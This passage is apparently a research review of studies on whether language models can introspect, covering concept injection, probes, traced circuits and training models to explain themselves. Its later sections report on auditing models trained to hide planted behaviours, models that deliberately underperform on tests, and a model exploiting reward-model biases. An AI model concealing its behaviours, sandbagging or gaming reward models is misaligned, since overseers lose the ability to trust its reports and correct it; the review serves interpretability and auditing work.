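A model may detect that something is wrong without detecting that someone has changed its activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this with "gaslighting" trials, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody changed the activations. Four open models often reported an injection, even when instructed to distinguish an injection from the prompt's influence. The models seem to have detected that their state was unusual, whatever the cause. In one condition of the Latent Introspection study, the researchers falsely told Qwen in the prompt that they had fine-tuned it towards a concept, and it did about as well as when the prompt was correct.

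Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense has two requirements, one of which is privileged access. Some earlier tests fail to establish it. Ji-An and colleagues, for instance, labelled short descriptions of people's conduct according to a model's activations and found that the model could learn to predict the labels from examples. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the words of the descriptions, and these predicted such labels at least as well as the model did. Concept injection meets the privileged access requirement by design, because the words stay the same.

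The other requirement is second-order computation, meaning the model must represent its own state as a state and not merely react to it. A short program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some threshold. It would detect many injections, but nobody would say it was reflecting on its thoughts. A model also uses its activations to judge whether a film review is positive, and this isn't introspection either. Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness requires something similar to second-order computation, and he acknowledged that he had only indirect evidence for it.

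He did find that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while also reporting an unrelated word he had injected over it. This suggests that they do not simply mistake an injection for text. But they could do both without detecting where the word came from. Injecting *bread*, for example, would make it the most likely answer to a question about what word they had in mind, while the sentence would remain the most likely answer to a request to copy it. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on the Claude model, which is not available outside Anthropic.

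### A circuit that switches off "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers looked for the parts of a network that produce these reports. They worked mainly with 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, another open model, and found a two-stage circuit. By default, features in the later layers, which they called gates, push the model to answer no. Other features, in the layers just after the injection, respond to disturbances and suppress the gates, so the model can answer yes. Different concepts activate different first-stage features, but these act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits what Lederman and Mahowald found.

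The researchers also tested whether the model reports an injection only because some concepts happen to push it towards saying yes. If so, pushes in opposite directions should never both produce a yes. They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between them, first in one direction and then in the other. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported an injection both times, so its reports must depend on more than a single direction in its activations.

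This ability seems to come from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. OLMo, another open model, has public versions from each stage of training. The version trained on pairs of better and worse responses was the first that could distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model only imitates good responses, was not enough.

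Later training may also teach models to deny what they detect. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, its detection rate for injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. Chatbots learn to deny having thoughts or inner states, and this habit may extend to the question about injected thoughts. It could also explain why the signs of a yes answer faded in Qwen's last layers.

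The reports are grounded, at least for injections, because the disturbance causes them through a circuit that researchers can trace and interrupt. But the circuit looks more like an alarm than a record of the model's thoughts, since its first stage responds to disturbances in many different directions, and more strongly to larger ones. Lindsey had thought a narrow mechanism of this kind likely. He reasoned that it must have developed for some other purpose, because no model encounters injections during training.

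### The gap between activations and reports

In August, Ferrara (2026) reported a more negative result in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which tested eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters. He gave them ordinary test questions on subjects such as arithmetic, science and programming. While a model processed a question, he altered some of its activations, for example by scaling or replacing them, and asked whether its computation had changed. For comparison, he also asked this when he had altered nothing and when he had made a random change. He also had an unaltered copy of the model guess from the visible text alone.

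He scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that the model gives stronger signs of having detected a change in a randomly chosen altered run than in a randomly chosen unaltered one, with ties counting as half. If a model's scores are 0.9 and 0.4 in two altered runs and 0.6 and 0.2 in two unaltered ones, the altered run has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A model that guesses or always gives the same answer gets 0.5.

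None of the eight models did better than chance, but most of the data came from two of them, which Ferrara also examined with probes:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the model's own reports | 0.5005 | 0.5011 |
| Accuracy of a probe at the altered layer | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy of probes at later layers | no errors in 48 tests | no errors in 48 tests |

Together, the two models had an AUROC of 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs. Ferrara calculated that any real advantage over guessing was smaller than 0.0015. There may be no advantage at all, because a different rule for counting unreadable answers would have put the result below chance. A separate comparison of all eight models also found no advantage overall, but it had only 508 pairs, too few to say much about any single model.

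The activations therefore contained clear evidence of the change, up to the last layers before the answer, but the answers did not reflect it. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the report. A copy of Qwen that he had fine-tuned to report such changes made no mistakes in 200 trials, which showed that a model could pass his test.

Qwen almost always answered that nothing had changed, and a model that does this will score 0.5 however much it detects. The signs of a yes in the middle layers of the other Qwen model show that a model can detect a change without reporting it. When Ferrara asked Qwen how confident it was in its answer, it tended to be less confident after an alteration (AUROC 0.647), which is slight evidence of detection. His models were also smaller than most models that detected injections in other studies. His alterations did not add a recognisable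 concept, which may matter because Lindsey found that Claude had much more difficulty detecting random patterns than meaningful ones.

A probe's success is also weaker evidence than it seems of what a model could report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations for one of them and asked the model which sentence it was. Because the model had to pick a sentence, a general tendency to say yes could not help it. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

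| Stage of training | Accuracy of a probe | Accuracy of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | not reported |
| Early in training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Altering the activations for a sentence leaves a trace in later activations because of how the network is built. A probe could therefore find some trace of the alteration even in a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing and so cannot introspect. The probe learns where to look from labelled examples, but the model gets no such examples.

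Rubin and colleagues also found that the gap between probe and model can be small. The finished model's 89.6% accuracy came from alterations at the first layer, which the researchers chose because it gave the best answers. With alterations at layer 6, its accuracy was only 37.7%. A model that fails at one layer may succeed at another, so Ferrara's result doesn't show that open models in general can't report such changes. The 89.6% also doesn't show that the model has broad access to its own workings, because it may only be detecting an obvious trace.

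### Where the dispute stands

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of this research in December and repeated several of the experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy". He thinks other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection and generally undermine the case for it. He considers the question open because the companies that own the models most likely to be able to introspect do not let outsiders examine them in this way. But he thinks those companies' researchers now have to show that their models are different.

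Lindsey's best results come from Claude models, and no outsider has been able to repeat them on the same models with the stricter controls. For open models, the evidence that some injections affect later reports is fairly strong, since it includes experiments with stored activations and a traced circuit. The evidence that these models can identify what changed, or recognise that the change was internal, is much weaker.

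### From a planted concept to a rule

Even a model that detected every injected concept might be unable to explain how it forms a plural or adds two numbers. An injected concept is a pattern that nothing in the text accounts for, whereas a rule operates as part of the model's normal processing. When Claude adds 36 and 59, the features for the last digit are supposed to be active, so a mechanism that detects unusual activity should not respond to them.

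Explaining an output also requires more than reporting an injection. A model that reports a thought about bread has named one concept. To explain why it wrote *wugs*, it would have to identify which feature of the word mattered and how that feature led to the ending. Lederman and Mahowald's models often failed even to name the concept. Reading the activations from outside does not provide this causal explanation either, since the verbaliser's descriptions rarely stated what had caused what.

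Researchers could test explanations more directly by changing a step in how a model reaches its answer. For 36 + 59, they could replace the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9, as they did with the journal citation. Suppose the model then answered 98. If it still said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15 and carried the 1, its explanation would not depend on the changed step. If it mentioned two nines, the explanation might be grounded, but the researchers would have to check that the model had not worked backwards from the 8.

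Among the injection studies, Lindsey's experiment with forced words comes closest to such a test. The model's claim that it had meant to say *bread* depended on its earlier activations, so that part of its reply was grounded. But the reason it gave for thinking of bread was invented, since the word was in those activations only because Lindsey had injected it.

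## Can models be trained to report on themselves truthfully?

In Ferrara's experiments, only a copy of Qwen that he had trained to report changes to its activations did so reliably. Models sometimes report on themselves accurately without such training, as Qwen3-32B did when it learned the preferences of invented characters, but developers cannot rely on this. They could instead train models to report on themselves, if they had correct answers to use.

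Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. These ratings reward plausible explanations, even when they don't describe what the model did. For example, Claude used two paths to add 36 and 59 but claimed that it carried a 1. If raters compared that claim with a true account of the two paths, most would probably prefer the false claim, and training on their ratings would make Claude more likely to repeat it.

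Researchers have therefore looked for correct answers that do not depend on how an explanation sounds. They can measure what happens inside a model, or plant something in the model and train it to report that.

### Answers from measurement

Li and colleagues trained one model, the explainer, to answer questions about another, the target. When a model explained itself, the explainer began as a copy of the target, and only the copy was trained further. There were three kinds of question:

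- *What does this feature respond to?* The explainer receives a direction in the target's activations, in the place where a word would normally go. If the direction is active on *Tokyo*, *NYC* and *Paris*, a good answer is "city names". The correct answers came from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features with machine-written labels.
- *What would this internal change do?* The target reads "Paris is the capital of", but the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to say whether the target's answer would change, and to what.
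- *Did this part of the input matter?* The target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer has to say what the target would answer without the hint.

For the last two, the researchers found the correct answers by making the change and recording what the target did. To score the feature descriptions, another model rated, out of 100, how well they matched the labels of 1,550 new features. The other scores are percentages of answers that were completely right.

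| Question | Target | Target's own trained copy | Other model, trained | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
| Internal change | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama) | 5.0 |
| Internal change | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 41.7 (Qwen) | 3.2 |
| Hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama) | 8.9 |
| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 56.7 (Qwen) | 8.1 |

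Training made a large difference. Without it, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in 8.6% of cases, when the true figure was about half. Models also learned to explain themselves from less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own.

Li and colleagues treat the advantage of self-explanation as evidence of privileged access. For features, a simpler explanation is that a copy of Llama can already read Llama's activations, whereas another model has to learn to translate them. Llama 3.1 70B, though much larger than the target, scored only 63.9 when it had to learn this translation from scratch, but 74.1 when the researchers trained the translation beforehand. The simpler explanation would also explain why models closely related to the target did as well as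 its own copy.

Qwen's advantage on internal changes comes mostly from something other than reading the inserted activations. A Qwen explainer trained without seeing them still got 59.9% of answers right, while Llama got 54.1% even though it saw them. Qwen can probably work out how it would normally complete the sentence, which is the correct answer whenever the change has no effect. The same could be true of hints, since Qwen may be able to work out which letter it would choose without one. But self-simulation did not help the 2024 models on a similar question, so this explanation is uncertain.

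### Answers from planted behaviours

When researchers have planted a behaviour, they know what a correct report should say. Shenoy and colleagues used this to train an *introspection adapter*, which makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned:

1. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as introducing mistakes when asked to correct spelling.
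2. They trained a single adapter to work with all the copies. With it attached, each copy had to describe its own behaviour in answer to questions such as whether it had any unusual characteristics.
3. They trained the adapter further on pairs of reports, so that it would favour accurate ones over invented ones.
4. They attached it to new models and asked similar questions.

The adapter is the same for every copy, and the general questions do not reveal the behaviour, so the adapter can be right about many different copies only by using something in each one.

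On new behaviours of the kinds used in training, adapters for the Qwen3 family were right 37.7% of the time with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 77.3% with a 14-billion-parameter one. AuditBench was a harder test. It contains 56 models trained not to confess their hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests. An AI investigator that could use the adapter and had ten guesses per attempt identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

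The reports often described a behaviour without its cause or purpose. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in cipher. A program that drew five guesses from the adapter's reports identified the models' willingness to comply 57.8% of the time, but the reports did not mention the cipher. A Llama version of the model trained to exploit reward-model biases reported 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter and two without it, but never mentioned trying to please reward models.

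The adapter also produces many false reports. When applied to the original Llama, which had no planted behaviour, it often described behaviours from the copies used to train it. For two models that deliberately did badly on tests, 33.0% of responses claimed some form of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of responses from comparable models that didn't underperform deliberately. The details were usually wrong too. A typical report was that the model would get questions about current events wrong unless the user gave a password, which was a pattern from the training copies.

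A developer may most want to know about behaviours that were already in the original model. To test this, Shenoy and colleagues started from a model with a hidden behaviour, made their training copies from it, and never trained the adapter to mention that behaviour. With the adapter, the models reported the two behaviours tested 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours after training the adapter. Even the lower rates are an improvement, because the models never reported the behaviours without an adapter.

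Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out knowledge the models already have. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed pattern to the activations at a single layer made correct reports more than twice as common. A fixed pattern cannot contain the details of many different behaviours, so most of the details must come from the copies. But this knowledge may be shallow. A copy that has learned to bring up tidal pools in any context may also bring them up when someone asks about its habits. The researchers do not claim that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense, and they say future work would have to test whether it does.

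### Answers from planted disturbances

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained small Llama models to identify which of ten numbered sentences had a concept injected into its activations. They avoided yes-or-no questions because injections made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer yes to any question. The effect was almost identical whether they asked about an injected thought or asked if people can breathe underwater.

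They tested the models on new concepts, at several layers and strengths. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

The smallest model clearly learned the task, but it is much less clear that it learned anything more general. Hahami and colleagues also asked which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, which they had not trained the model to judge. The best version of the 1B model improved from 30.2% to 52.2%, which they describe as generalisation, but guessing would score 50%. The version that was best at locating injections scored 47.8%.

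Training with random patterns instead of concepts raised the 1B model's accuracy at locating concepts only to 14.9%. If the model had learned to detect any disturbance, random patterns should have worked better. The task may also require little knowledge of a model's workings. Rubin and colleagues found that an injection leaves a trace even in an untrained network, and a model could learn to detect such traces without being able to report how it normally reaches an answer.

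### The case for training self-reports

Belinda Li, who also led the study of explainers, makes a broader case for this kind of training in *Introspective Interpretability* (2026). In one of the essay's examples, a medical model diagnoses acid reflux and a user wants to know why. At present, getting a trustworthy answer would require special tools and someone who can use them. If the model could explain itself truthfully, the user could ask it directly and follow up in the same conversation.

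Li expects self-explanation to need less training data than explanation by another model, as it did in the experiments. Models might also combine several kinds of self-report to answer questions they weren't trained on. Models have combined other skills in this way, but Li lists doing so with self-reports as an open problem.

Training could also change a model's behaviour to match its explanations. Instead of training Claude to describe its two paths for addition, developers could train it to carry the 1, as it says it does. Li thinks this would make models more predictable, because it would favour methods that people can describe. It would also give users more control. For example, the medical model would be more likely to ignore patients' gender if asked to.

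Part of this case depends on privileged access. Li argues that a model has direct access to its own computations, while an outside explainer has only what researchers give it. But a model can carry out a computation without being able to describe it, as the models that learned to subtract did. Karvonen and colleagues also found no advantage for self-explanation when the self-explaining model and the outside explainer had the same training. If they are right, self-explanation may not be more accurate or use fewer resources than explanation by another model, though it could still be more convenient.

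### Learned guesses, unplanted behaviours and wrong labels

A trained model may have learned which explanations tend to be right. Li points out that *Paris* and *capital* obviously matter more than *the* in "Paris is the capital of", so a model can say so without examining itself. Its account might be accurate but not grounded, like that of a linguist who works out a rule of her native language from examples. Rubin and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zilu Tang and others, which found that accurate reports about an internal signal can rely on other information correlated with it.

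Success with planted behaviours may also not carry over to a model's other behaviours. When Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of behaviour categories used to train Qwen3-14B's adapter from one to seven, the rate of correct reports on new behaviours from the training categories rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then stopped improving. Planted behaviours are also unusually easy to describe, since researchers start with a description and train the model to fit it. Behaviours that arise in ordinary training may be more like the many small patterns that Llama uses for arithmetic, which no short description captures.

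When the reference answers used in training come from interpretability tools, the model is also trained on the tools' mistakes. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that had received the lowest possible score, and blamed the explainer without qualification for only about 27% of them. In about 43%, the catalogue's label was vague or wrong. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than" but was labelled as being about computing. The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts.

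That example shows that an explainer can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on when their errors are scattered. But it has no such protection against errors that all the labels share. The labels describe the text that activates a feature, for instance, but not the feature's effect on the output, so an explainer trained on them could learn to leave out those effects.

The correct answers can also go out of date, because training a model to explain itself may change how it works. Li and colleagues avoided this by training a copy of the model to explain the original. If a developer released the trained copy, its explanations might still describe the original instead of the model people were using. They suggest generating new answers during training, but this would take a lot of computation.

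### Testing for a grounded report

Accuracy on new examples cannot rule out a learned guess, because a good guess is accurate too. Other tests can separate the two more effectively:

| Test | A grounded report should | A learned guess should |
|---|---|---|
| Change the state behind the behaviour, but not the text | Change with it | Stay the same |
| Hide the internal evidence from the explainer | Become much less accurate | Stay about as accurate |
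| Choose cases where the obvious explanation is wrong | Still be right | Give the obvious explanation |
| Ask a model that has no planted behaviour | Mention none | Often name one from training |

Existing results bear on some of these. Li and colleagues' explainers were almost as accurate without access to the inserted activations, and the introspection adapter reported behaviours that the original Llama did not have.

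The first test is the most direct, but researchers have to make the change without retraining the model, to avoid the causal bypassing that Morris and Plunkett described. Suppose a model plays down fire risks and reports that it does. Researchers could look for the activations that produce the bad advice and suppress them while the model runs. If the model then gave sound advice but still said that it played down fire risks, its report would not depend on the state behind the advice.

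Researchers could also check whether the same parts of the network matter for the behaviour and the report, as Atkinson and colleagues did with preferences. This test could in principle work even for reports in a language nobody could read. Comparing the model with an equally trained outsider tests something else, since a report can be grounded even if an outsider could have given it.

Researchers can change a model's activations during training as well as testing. According to Rubin and colleagues, Tang's study found that training on such changes made reports depend less on information that merely accompanies the signal. If researchers use the same kinds of change for both, though, a model may pass the test by learning to recognise those changes. They would need to reserve some kinds for the test.
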